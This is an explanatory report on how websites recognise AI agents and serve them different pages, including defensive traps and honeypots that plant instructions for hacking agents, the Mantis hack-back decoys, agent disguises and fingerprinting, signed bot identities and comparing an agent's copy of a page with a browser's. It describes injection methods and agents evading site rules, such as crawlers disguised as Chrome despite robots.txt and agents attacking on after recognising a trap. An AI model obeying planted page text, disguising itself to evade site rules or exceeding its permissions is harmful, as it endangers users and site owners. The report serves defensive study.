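Andrews's scan also found 139 sites with a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. On 136 of them, the server had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A server that does this could then serve the bot a different page, though the header alone doesn't show that it did.

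### No confirmed criminal case

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues mention reports from 2026 of "sponsored copy, a defamatory biography and decoy pages" that sites served only to AI fetchers. The sponsored copy is TIME's, the biography is from SPLX's 2025 demonstration with the fictional designer, and the decoy pages are from Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, also from 2025. None of the three is a crime by an outside attacker.

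Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported injected instructions on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues describe some of them as dynamic and obfuscated, and Andrews notes that Unit 42 listed ten ways to deliver them, from zero-size text to words placed in a web address. These methods hide instructions from a person looking at the page, but they don't require the server to send agents a different page.

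Some real websites contain hostile instructions, and some serve separate pages to AI systems, but the public record apparently contains no confirmed criminal case that combines the two. A victim would have trouble proving one without a saved copy of what the agent received.

### What the surveys would miss

PARALLAX could have missed hostile pages shown only to verified agents, because it cannot send requests from OpenAI's or Anthropic's published addresses. A site that checked those addresses first would have blocked the researchers' imitation agent or shown it the ordinary page. The researchers saw pages from a genuine address only through Anthropic's fetcher, which they used on 326 pages.

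Many browsing agents identify themselves to websites as Chrome, which PARALLAX uses to represent a human visitor. PARALLAX tested a simple download client and two forms of Chromium, but no agent framework. Its visits would not have triggered a trap that checks for ChatGPT Agent's 13 processor cores or for one framework's way of typing. They also involved no clicking or form-filling, so a page that turns harmful only after detecting an agent's behaviour would have appeared harmless.

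The Common Crawl scans start by searching for phrases common in prompt injections, so they would miss false prices, an invented biography or an advertisement that contained no such phrase. PARALLAX can detect added text regardless of its wording, but the researchers found three of their four sites only by reading the added passages. Neither approach would detect a message in an image.

**Sites that refuse the archive.** In August, Lane found that TIME turned away Common Crawl's crawler, so a scan of the archive that month would have contained none of its advertisements. (PARALLAX did receive them under that crawler's name in October, so TIME may have changed its rule, or the program making the request may have mattered again.)

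A phishing site that lasts a few days has little chance of reaching the top 10,000 or of being online during a monthly crawl. Of the pages where Khodayari and colleagues found instructions and that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one then. That may be partly because a crawler that follows links and site maps tends to find older pages. The researchers added Censys and Shodan to reach servers that nobody links to, but a careful attacker could recognise those scanners too and send them the clean page, as Zychlinski's design does with known security crawlers.

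## How do site owners use traps against unwanted agents?

Site owners set traps to protect content from scrapers, catch AI agents that are trying to break in, spot thieves who use stolen passwords, and reduce the load from crawlers. Refusing bots by name stops some of these visitors, but a bot's operator can notice the refusal and try again under another name. A trap can keep the bot busy while the owner works out what it is.

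AI has made scraping much easier. *WebCloak* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) timed five experts who wrote scrapers by hand and five novices who used AI tools. The experts took about 31 minutes per website, and the novices took 1.5 to 4 minutes.

Intrusions have become faster too. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI attacker can turn a first foothold into a full compromise within hours, before the owner can fix the flaw. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), from the security company Tracebit, recommends traps to give owners time to contain such an attack.

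### Palisade's honeypot for hacking agents

*Optional Traps* (2026) explains that any contact with a decoy server is suspicious because the server has no real users. But conventional bots and human hackers also attack decoys, so identifying AI agents requires a further test.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy of this kind that they built at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. It accepted logins over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. To attract attackers, they gave it sensitive-looking domain names and ten network addresses in various countries.

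Researchers put a request addressed to language models in a honeypot's login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. The request was to enter a special command, which in one version had to include the name of the first US president. A conventional bot can't follow such a request, but a person can, so the researchers also measured response times. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the request and type a reply. Speed alone would not have identified agents, because most conventional bots were just as fast.

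The table shows the results from the paper and from the latest available copy of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard.

| Data up to | Attempts | Followed the planted text | Also answered quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | – |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

These figures are a poor guide to how many AI agents attacked the server. An agent that ignored the text would have counted as a conventional bot, and one that answered slowly would have looked like a person. Some of the 14 may be the same agent, since they came from only seven addresses. In an early case, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person who had followed the instructions in the text.

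Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a newer decoy for a company's internal network. It is a web server that greets visiting agents and offers to help them reach their goal, then alerts the security team when one accepts.

### Cloak, Honey, Trap

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) introduces 15 techniques for planting misleading text among a network's real files, logs and web pages. Some steer an agent away from valuable machines, some expose it, and others slow it down or stop it.

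Researchers have used special characters to tell language models from people. These characters look one way on a screen but reach a model differently. If a decoy password contains one, a person and a model will copy it differently, and the login attempt shows which of them read it. The researchers compared a person's copy with copies made by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Detection rates varied by character, but some characters worked consistently on all four models.

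Other techniques exploit the way agents search. The researchers gave PentestGPT, an AI hacking tool, access to a file server where one attractively named folder contained 250 more, each nested inside the last. In 20 trials, it consistently reached the innermost one. In another test, they lured it into listing more than 2,000 files. The list stayed in its history and made every later step 60 times slower. When they planted files that referred to one another in a circle, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o began to invent hidden files after three rounds and passwords after eight.

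Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report that their defences protected all 11 practice machines they tested. They judged individual techniques less strictly, counting one based on false information as successful if the information entered the agent's summary of what it knew, even if the attack continued. They also assumed that no person would step in when an agent got stuck.

### WebCloak

WebCloak protects the images on a page without trying to recognise the visitor. Everyone gets the same kind of page, which people and scrapers read differently.

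Most AI scrapers first reduce a page to a short text version, and they rely on standard HTML tags to find the images. WebCloak replaces those tags with random ones that change every session and encrypts the images' addresses. A script then restores the images in the visitor's browser. WebCloak also surrounds each image with text that people don't see, which might describe the image as a placeholder or forbid its extraction. The researchers had one model draft this text and another try to scrape the page, then kept the drafts that worked best.

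Li and colleagues tested WebCloak on saved copies of 237 pages from 50 popular websites, using three scrapers: a program written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Crawl4AI and Browser Use. The scrapers found an average of about 58% of the image addresses without WebCloak and none with it. The abstract reports 88.7% without WebCloak, but that figure comes from 27 pages the researchers chose because they were especially easy to scrape. The table shows the share of image addresses found on those 27 pages.

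| Added defence | Gemini's program | Crawl4AI | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 95.3% | 77.7% |
| Scrambling the whole page's code | 0% | 95.3% | 74.6% |
| Loading the images by script | 0% | 89.8% | 74.3% |
| Renaming image tags in a fixed way | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic warnings to AI systems | 81.8% | 80.5% | 57.8% |
| WebCloak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fixed renaming did nearly as well as WebCloak until the attacker adapted. When the researchers used a model to analyse the page and write a new scraper against it, that scraper recovered 52.3% of the addresses. Against WebCloak, even an attacker who knew how the defence worked and told the scraper to ignore the warnings recovered at most 1.6%.

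In a study of 35 people, about nine in ten noticed no harm to their browsing. But pages loaded more slowly. The largest item on the page took 4.5 seconds longer to appear on Chrome for Mac and about one second longer on Windows. Preparing the misleading text also takes around three minutes per page, which is a problem for sites that change constantly.

### AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025 as a trap for crawlers that ignore a site's request to stay away. It adds links that people don't see, which lead to a maze of pages written by a language model. Cloudflare treats a visitor that goes several links deep as very likely to be a bot, and uses what it learns to recognise the same bot elsewhere.

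The test detects any software that follows hidden links, whether or not it uses a language model. An agent that works from screenshots would never see the links. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how many crawlers AI Labyrinth catches or how much it costs their operators.

### Traps can catch a customer's assistant

A trap responds to what a visitor does, so it can also catch a customer's agent that behaves like a scraper. If a shopper asks an agent to compare photographs of sofas on a page with WebCloak, the agent might read that the photographs are placeholders or that it isn't allowed to use them. In that case, the shop has misled a potential buyer.

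Disabled people are particularly exposed because some rely on software to read or operate a page. WebCloak puts some of its misleading text in images' alt attributes, which normally hold the descriptions that screen readers speak aloud to blind people. It can also turn an image into a generic block, which may leave the screen reader with no description to read. Some of its other hidden text is outside the visible area, where screen readers usually still find it. Li and colleagues checked how pages looked and loaded, but they don't mention screen readers in their stated limitations.

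This problem is hard to avoid because some agents read the accessibility tree, which browsers also supply to screen readers. Text that reaches those agents will often reach blind visitors too.

Site owners can avoid catching honest visitors by putting traps where those visitors have no reason to go. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues rule out any change that breaks a system or might confuse its legitimate users. They suggest places such as comments in a page's code, unused settings and invented log entries. This protects people, but a customer's AI assistant may still find the comments if it reads the page's code. A decoy server is safer, since no shopping assistant needs to log in to one. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes another precaution, diverting visitors to an isolated copy of the site only after confirming that they are attackers.

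A site can also give a warning before setting a trap, for example by listing the forbidden pages in its robots.txt file. Crawlers that obey the file stay out, so the trap catches only those that don't. Fayolle and colleagues found that robots.txt stopped none of the browsing agents they tested, so such agents are less likely to benefit from the warning.

A notice that agents will read may work better, and may even make the trap unnecessary. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that a planted message saying that nobody was allowed to test the machine's security led a model to call off its attack. A site owner can post such a notice without deceiving anyone, as long as it is true.

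### How does a defensive trap differ from a hostile page?

Site owners' traps use much the same techniques as attacks on agents. Chen and colleagues put decoy text meant for scrapers in the same threat model as sponsored text and attacks. Zychlinski proposes the reverse, in which decoy agents visit websites and raise an alarm when a page tries to extract secrets from them.

A defensive trap is easiest to justify when the agent it targets had no permission to access the system. Someone who sends an agent to break into a server has no right to accurate information from it, but a shop has invited its customers, and probably their AI assistants too. Scrapers are a harder case because the pages they copy are public.

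The harm these defences do also matters, since some only waste an intruder's time while others take over its computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got all three of the AI hacking tools they tested to run untrusted code, which could give a defender access to the attacker's machine. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a system whose decoys inject instructions into attacking agents. In one mode, these instructions lead the agent to compromise its operator's machine.

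Pasquini and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Mantis, now consider such methods unsuitable for general use because they can amount to hacking back. Hacking back may be illegal even in self-defence, and it could also harm bystanders, since attackers often work from computers they have taken over.

A site owner can also announce that the site uses decoys without saying where they are, while an attacker depends on the victim never finding out. But Pasquini and colleagues note that a deception loses its effect as it becomes public, so they built an automated process for designing new ones.

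### Do these traps still work on newer models?

*Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues including Reworr, comes close to retesting Palisade's approach. The researchers planted text in the same style in a decoy service and asked attacking agents to send the name of their model to a particular address. They ran the test 30 times with five models from 2026: Claude Opus 5, two versions of GLM-5.3 and two of DeepSeek-V4.

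No agent gave its real name. In nine of the runs, the agent had seen a server name containing the word "trap". In the other 21 runs, every agent called the text a prompt injection, and 12 concluded from it that the machine was a honeypot or trap. They kept attacking, but one warned other agents about the decoy in its final report.

The agents still sent 27 messages to the address, most of them empty or with a placeholder or false name. Palisade's test required only a reaction, so the method might still reveal that a language model is present, though the 27 messages could have come from a few runs. By contrast, one of the team's decoys that require a model's name before granting access received the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack.

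The response-time test may be more outdated. Reworr and Volkov set the 1.7-second limit using GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons at length before each command could easily exceed it.

No one appears to have published a retest of the full set of techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect most of them to last, because 11 of the 15 rely on false information rather than on a technical flaw in a particular model. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites a 2026 finding that supports this view, that agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. An intruding agent may have little to lose by trying a suspicious password. The techniques based on unusual characters are more likely to stop working, since they depend on how each model processes text.

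*Optional Traps* points out that few studies compare a system with traps to an equally secure one without them. Unless more studies do so, further tests on newer models will not show how much the traps themselves contribute.

Li and colleagues tested WebCloak with models from 2025 or earlier. A better model would not necessarily defeat its random tags, because they exploit the way frameworks shorten pages. The researchers argue that frameworks have to shorten pages because the average page in the study's collection is about 332,000 tokens long, more than twice what GPT-4o could process at once. But Gemini 1.5 Pro could already process 2 million tokens, so the main reason to shorten pages now is cost.

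WebCloak also leaves the images visible on screen. In the paper's tests, this mattered little because Claude 3.5's computer-use tool found at most 21% of the images on any of five unprotected pages. Agents have since become much better at operating a screen, and one that works from screenshots can see whatever WebCloak restores for people.

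## Should an agent hide what it is or prove it?

An agent's maker can try to make it look like a person or like every other agent, or can let it prove its identity. The table shows what a hostile site could learn in each case and includes two ways to limit what a proof reveals.

| Strategy | Does the site know it's an agent? | Does the site know which product? |
|---|---|---|
| Look like a person | Not if the disguise is complete | Often, if the disguise has flaws |
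| Look like every other agent | Yes | Not if all the products are alike enough |
| Sign every request | Yes | Yes, almost certainly |
| Sign only for chosen sites | At those sites, and elsewhere if other traits reveal it | The same |
| Show an anonymous credential | Usually | Not from the credential, but perhaps from other traits |

A complete disguise would give the best protection against honeypots, because the site would send the agent the page meant for people. But the disguises researchers have tested failed once the attacker adapted. For an agent that runs on its maker's servers, the best compromise is probably to sign its requests to sites the user has reason to trust and not identify itself to other sites.

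### Disguises that contradict themselves

A framework that overrides some of a browser's properties can create contradictions between headers or between other properties. For example, the time zone, language and network address should all match the same location.

Suppose 20% of a site's visitors have their clocks on New York time and 10% connect from Los Angeles. Hardly any visitors will have both traits, far fewer than the 2% expected if the traits were independent, so two common traits can form a very rare combination. People who travel or use a VPN can produce such mismatches too, so one contradiction is weak evidence of an agent. But a framework that gives every copy the same false values, as Skyvern did with its screen size and time zone, produces the same contradictions repeatedly.

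An agent that doesn't alter its user's browser has no such contradictions, so a site has to rely on the agent's behaviour to recognise it. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. That would make them harder to recognise, but it would also help ticket scalpers and password thieves, and sites might respond by adding more checks for everyone.

### Why random delays don't hide the model

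Even an agent that can't pass for a person might hide which model controls it. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions because timing contributed most to their classifier's predictions. Longer delays made the classifier less accurate, but it recovered most of its accuracy on all four task sets after they retrained it on delayed visits.

The arithmetic of random delays helps explain why. A delay drawn evenly from 0 to 5 seconds has a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √12, or about 1.4 seconds. Suppose one model normally pauses for 5 seconds and another for 7. With the delays, their averages become 7.5 and 9.5 seconds. A classifier that has never seen delayed visits may mistake the faster model for the slower one, but the gap between them is still 2 seconds. Over 25 pauses, the delays add an uncertainty of 1.4 ÷ √25, or about 0.3 seconds, to each average,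 so a classifier retrained on delayed visits can still tell the models apart.

Delays also leave the agent's choices unchanged, such as where it clicks, so the classifier can fall back on those.

To remove the timing differences between models, every agent would have to act at the pace of the slowest model. If models needed between 5 and 12 seconds per step, a 20-step task that took the fastest model 100 seconds would take 240. Users would wait longer on every site so that their agents could hide from a few hostile ones, and click positions could still identify the model.

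### A fixed browsing procedure

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried to make four open-weight models browse the same way on the WebShop tasks in Browser Use. They told each model to start with a single short search, inspect the results in order, check the product's details, avoid unnecessary return visits, take one action at a time and stop once the best product was in the cart. The table gives the macro-F1; guessing would score about 0.25.

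| Visits used for training | Tested on ordinary visits | Tested on visits with the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| With the procedure | – | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The procedure confused a classifier that had not been trained on it, but the models could still be told apart. The retrained classifier did slightly better than the original. Perhaps the procedure made each model's visits more consistent, although a change in server speed between the recordings could have had the same effect. An attacker who trains on visits with and without the procedure doesn't need to know whether an agent is using it.

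The researchers suggest that a secret or frequently changed procedure would force attackers to collect more data. This would help a commercial agent only a little, because an attacker can subscribe to it and record its current behaviour. New recordings would cost roughly $100 per model by the earlier estimate, so the maker would have to change the procedure very often to make the attack expensive.

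A stronger defence would have the framework standardise the timing, click positions and order of actions, instead of asking the model to do it. The researchers did not test this. It could remove more of the differences, but it might stop a model from taking a sensible shortcut or recovering from a mistake.

### Looking like every other agent

Tor Browser shows how uniformity can protect people. It sends its users' traffic through a chain of servers run by volunteers, which hides their network addresses, and it tries to make their browsers look alike so that users are harder to tell apart. For example, it reports the same time zone to every site and rounds the size of the window so that fewer sizes are possible.

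Some privacy tools instead give a browser new random values from time to time, which makes it harder to link one visit to the next. But an attacker running a honeypot wants to know what kind of visitor the agent is, and unusual random values can reveal that on the first visit.

Uniformity has a similar limit. Tor Browser doesn't hide that someone is using Tor, because the addresses of the servers where traffic leaves the network are public. Some sites block those addresses or show extra CAPTCHAs to visitors who use them. If all agents looked alike, a hostile site could still recognise them as agents and send them all the same trap, as Zychlinski's demonstration did. Uniformity would only prevent the site from choosing a different payload for each product.

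Even that would require competing companies to agree on a browser version, a window size, the hardware their machines report, and the way their agents type, scroll and click. They would also have to release updates together, since a product that updated a week late would stand out. They have little commercial reason to cooperate. A company may want its agent to be faster than its rivals', and a company with a good reputation may want sites to recognise its agent.

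Some of this uniformity could arise without an agreement if many agents rented browsers from the same hosting company. But the model could still be identified, as it was when Lugoloobi and colleagues ran all 14 models in one framework.

### How Web Bot Auth proves an identity

Anyone can copy a User-Agent header, so proving an identity requires something an impostor can't copy. Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

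1. The agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a standard address on its own domain.
3. For each request, the agent signs the site's name or the page's full address. It also signs the current time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag for the protocol.
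4. The agent sends the signature and a list of what it covers in the request's headers. A further header can give the location of the key directory.
5. The site finds the public key, either in its own records or in the directory, and checks the signature and the expiry time.

If m stands for the signed details, the agent computes

s = Sign(private key, m),

and the site accepts the request only if Verify(public key, m, s) is true. The check fails if anyone changes m. A dishonest shop therefore can't take the signature it received and use it to pose as the agent at a bank, because the signature covers the shop's name.

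Someone who obtained the signature could still try to reuse it at the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that the agent include a random number it uses only once. The random number helps only if the site records the numbers it has received.

Requiring a valid signature would have exposed the password thieves who used the name of a well-known agent at an online marketplace, since they could not have produced one. But a signature proves only that the sender had access to the key, and an agent that a hostile page has already tricked will keep signing its requests.

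The method suits hosted agents much better than local ones. If a company put the same private key in every copy of a program, someone could extract it and sign anything. If each copy had its own key, the key could identify the user, and Meunier and Major forbid keys that belong to a particular person. The company could instead sign each request on its server, but it would then learn which sites its users visit.

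### Who signs?

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it in October 2025. The group was due to submit an authentication standard by April 30, 2026, according to the schedule on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. It adopted the draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, on September 1. Adoption makes the draft the group's document, but its details can still change.

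Some companies already use the protocol:

| Visitor | Does it sign its requests? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes |
| Google's AI browsing agent | Yes |
| Googlebot | No |
| Meta's Muse | A few of them |
| Instinct and Grok Bot | Few or none |

The Google entries come from Edge, a company that sells bot protection, and the last row comes from Fingerprint. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. DataDome noticed the signatures.

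Because adoption is so uneven, a site can infer little about a visitor from a missing signature. Edge advises customers to treat a missing signature as neutral, while Fingerprint labels it "bad". Meunier and Major distinguish a signature that fails the check from one the site can't check, for example because the key directory is offline. They advise sites to handle a visit with an uncheckable signature like any other unverified visit.

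An operator can also qualify as a known bot without signing. Under the rules in Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, it can publish its network addresses and keep a stable User-Agent header, or use reverse DNS, which links an address to a domain. Signatures mainly help small developers who have no addresses of their own. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, compares its signed identity to a passport and notes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

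### What a signature tells a hostile site

A hostile site can check an agent's signature as easily as an honest site can. The signature comes with the first request, so the attacker doesn't need to serve a harmless page and watch how the visitor behaves. The signature also lets the attacker exclude impostors, which would otherwise make a trap's results hard to interpret.

The signature may identify more than the company. Meunier and Major advise a developer with two agents to use separate keys if it wants sites to tell them apart. One request can also carry two signatures, for example one from the agent's operator and another from the company that hosts its browser, which lets the site identify both. The site's owner still can't be certain which model the agent uses, but can often guess if the operator develops its own.

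A site can also ask for a signature by refusing the unsigned request and listing the details the visitor should sign. An agent that always complies will identify itself to any site that asks.

This matters less if the site could have identified the agent anyway. ChatGPT Agent's TLS handshake already distinguished it from every other tool that Fayolle and colleagues tested, so its signature reveals little more. A signature would reveal more about an agent that runs in its user's everyday browser. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself.

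### Signing only for chosen sites

An operator can choose which requests its agent signs. The agent could sign at a bank or a large shop, where impersonation would do the most harm, and ignore signature requests from sites it doesn't know. Because each signature covers a site's name, a trusted page that loaded something from an unknown domain would not automatically reveal the agent to that domain.

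Someone would have to maintain the list of chosen sites, and it would probably favour big companies. A small shop that wanted to welcome agents might never get on it. The list would also fail when criminals took over a trusted site or posted hostile text there as a review or comment, because the agent would then identify itself to a dangerous page.

On all other sites, the agent still relies on a disguise, and its handshake or the way it types may reveal which product it is. But the approach prevents the worst outcome, in which a stranger's website gets a certified name just by asking for it. It also keeps honest sites from turning the agent away, since many sites refuse an AI name without proof but accept one from a verified fetcher.

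### Proving good standing without giving a name

A site can limit the number of requests from each bot without knowing who sent them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system in which a site learns only which organisation, called an anchor, vouched for a bot.

Suppose Alice and Bob each run an agent and register with the same anchor, which checks that they meet its requirements, such as owning a domain or being a registered company. The anchor gives each of them a signed endorsement. When Alice's agent visits a shop, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the agent holds a valid endorsement from that anchor and has not already used it there during the current period. The shop, or a service working for it, then issues a credential that is good for a limited number of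 requests. The issuer can't tell whether the agent is Alice's or Bob's.

The protection depends on how many bots share an anchor and how active each one is. If an anchor vouched for 1,000 equally active bots, the site would still need log₂ 1,000, or about 10, more bits of information to single one out. But if one product made 90% of the requests, a site that always guessed that product would be right 90% of the time.

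An anonymous credential would give only limited protection against an agent honeypot. Rescorla and Barnes say their system can be used to serve different content to bots and people. If an anchor certifies only bots, showing its credential reveals to a hostile site that the visitor is automated, which is all the information a simple trap requires. They also note that a site may identify a bot by its network address or fingerprint.

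The proposal has drawbacks for honest sites too, because they could neither keep a list of particular bots to block nor check how a named bot had behaved. Rescorla and Barnes accept this because they want to make it hard to discriminate against individual bots. They describe the design as early work that has had little security analysis. The IETF working group gave it 40 minutes at its July 2026 meeting, as much time as it gave the signature protocol it adopted in September.

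### Identifying the user behind an agent

Some site owners want to tell an agent's users apart as well as identify the agent. If thousands of people use the same hosted agent and one commits fraud, a site that blocks the agent also blocks everyone else who uses it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes Cloudflare's answer, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

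A hash function turns data into a string of fixed length, and the same data always produces the same string. A site can therefore recognise a returning account without learning the person's name. How well a hash protects privacy depends on what goes into it. If an operator computed

ID = H(secret, user),

the same person would have the same ID everywhere, and sites could combine their records. Computing

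ID = H(secret, user, site)

would give the person a different ID at each site. The secret matters in both cases, because without it someone could hash a list of likely email addresses and look for matches.

Either version would give a hostile site a new way to choose its victims. The site could attack one account while leaving most of the agent's users alone, or stop attacking an account after its owner complained. An auditor using the same agent under another account might then see nothing wrong. Meunier and Major warn against signing information that could link a user's activity in different places, so an operator would have good reason to send such an ID only to sites that need it.

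### Do site owners have a right to know?

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents the case for disclosure. As Rijo summarises it, a site bears the consequences when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, a criminal abuses a password, or an agent reads an article and nobody sees the advertisements. Cloudflare argues that users and sites should keep the same obligations to each other when an agent comes between them, and it wants sites to be able to hold both the user and the agent's operator responsible. Cloudflare sells the controls that would use the disclosed information, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

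The opposing argument is that an agent is the user's own tool. People don't need a shop's permission to use a particular browser, and they may not want the shop to know that software is comparing its prices. Rescorla and Barnes warn that sites could use named identities to block bots that serve the public, such as those that look for discrimination in job or housing advertisements. Noble's *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (EFF, 2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet.

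Part of the disagreement is about whom a bot works for. A training crawler serves the company that runs it, but Lee points out in *The age of agents* that bots no longer take directions only from their owners. Cloudflare has also argued that a visitor's intent and behaviour matter more than whether it is human, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". On that view, a site needs different information for different purposes. It may need only an anonymous credential to limit traffic, but it needs to know the account to settle a disputed purchase.

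In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and used robots.txt files to disallow all bots. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, it received other requests labeled as Chrome on a Mac, from addresses that Perplexity did not publish. Cloudflare estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt disallowed it.

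Perplexity called the accusation a sales pitch. It argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling, and that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of other Browserbase customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase.

Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity's service reached pages whose owner had told bots to stay away. It is weaker evidence of how much traffic came from Perplexity, because many companies' agents can share one hosting service's addresses. If both Browserbase and its customers had signed their requests, there would have been much less dispute about the amount. Signatures would not have settled whether robots.txt should apply to a page that a user has asked for.

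Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon alleged that Comet had disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept entering accounts after Amazon told Perplexity to stop, violating federal and California computer-fraud laws. Perplexity answered that Comet acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and should have the same access as the customer. Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells ads that its shoppers see and has its own shopping assistant.

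In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of the store. The judge reasoned that a customer's permission does not replace Amazon's. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold while Perplexity challenged it. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether Comet broke the law.

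Amazon already knew which customer's account each visit involved, so the dispute is about whether a shop may also identify the software a customer uses and refuse it. If Amazon's argument wins, an agent that poses as a person after a site has told it to stay out could expose its maker to a lawsuit. That would make it risky for a company to disguise its agent everywhere to protect it from honeypots, because the agent would also be hiding from honest shops.

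## What protects an agent that a hostile site has recognised?

Limits on what the agent can do protect it most reliably, because they still work even if a page tricks the model. For example, an agent that has no access to a private key can't hand it over. But these limits don't stop a site from giving the agent false information. The most direct way to detect that is to compare the page the agent gets with the one people get.

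| Defence | What it interrupts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing copies of the page | The secrecy of the agent-only page | Small changes, and traps that respond to behaviour |
| Auditing sites | The trap, before a user's agent reaches it | Traps that recognise the auditor |
| Filtering pages | The payload, before the model reads it | Reworded payloads and false facts |
| Marking page text as untrusted | The model's acceptance of the payload | Most of the influence, in a test with mild requests |
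| Limiting the agent's power | The harmful action | False facts |

### Comparing the agent's copy with a browser's

Chen and colleagues, who built PARALLAX, recommend that AI search services also fetch pages as an ordinary browser and flag any text found only in the AI's copy.

Suppose a user asks an agent about a hotel's cancellation policy. The agent's maker fetches the page as an ordinary browser just before and just after the agent's visit, and gets these invented results:

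| Text on the page | Browser, before | Agent | Browser, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation policy | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Rooms left (5 words) | Four | Three | Three |
| Guest review (25 words) | Review A | Review B | Review C |
| Request for the user's password (30 words) | No | Yes | No |

The agent's copy has 55 words in sentences that neither browser copy contains, 25 from review B and 30 from the password request. The page also changes by itself, so each browser copy has 30 words that the other lacks. Subtracting those 30 from the agent's 55 leaves 25, which is above PARALLAX's threshold of 8 to 16. Without the password request, the result would be −5 and there would be no alarm. A simpler check that flagged all new text would have flagged the harmless review too.

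PARALLAX found 97% of the planted changes with two browser copies, but only 77% with one, at a similar false-alarm rate. However, making three requests triples the agent's traffic to the site, and the agent has to wait for the last copy before it can act safely.

The comparison can miss small changes. If the site told only agents that the cancellation period was 24 hours, just one number would differ. On a 400-word page, that changes 5 of the 396 overlapping five-word sequences, giving a distance of about 0.025, half of PARALLAX's threshold. Checking only the facts the agent is about to use, such as a price or a deadline, would be more sensitive.

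Most of the differences such a system finds will be harmless, as they were in PARALLAX's survey. If the agent warned its user every time, the user would soon ignore the warnings. The agent could instead rely only on text that also appears in a browser copy. That would remove the hotel's password request and TIME's advertisements without anyone having to judge their intent. It would also remove useful documentation written for coding agents.

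The comparison fails if both visitors look automated. If the agent and the comparison browser connect from the same data centre, a hostile site may send the trap to both, and the copies will match. An ordinary browser on a home connection is more likely to pass as a human visitor. But if it shares the agent's IP address, the site can link the two visits and send both the same page.

It also fails if the trap appears only after the agent has typed or clicked. The comparison browser would have to repeat the agent's steps as a person would, and some steps, such as paying for a room, aren't safe to repeat.

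### Crawlers that change their appearance

An auditor can look for traps before users' agents reach them. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes a crawler that does this for phishing sites. It visits a suspicious link once and looks up similar sites in its records. It then gives a language model up to five cases in which a crawler reached the phishing page and five in which it didn't. The model suggests headers, a country and a type of network, and the crawler visits the link again with those settings.

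In March 2025, the researchers tested PhishParrot on 32,487 suspicious links, of which 15,309 led to phishing sites. With its most accurate detector, it found 95.0% of the phishing sites and had an overall accuracy of 92.7%. When a standard crawler fetched the pages for the same detector, those figures were 61.9% and 58.9%.

Cloaking probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The detector also raised false alarms on nearly half of the harmless links with the standard crawler, compared with about a tenth with PhishParrot, and cloaking doesn't make a harmless page look dangerous.

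PhishParrot used 91 different combinations of browser, network and location, and more than half of its visits came from home connections in Japan. An auditor that always used the same combination would have missed many of the conditions the attackers had set. The cheapest of the three language models cost about $0.002 per link.

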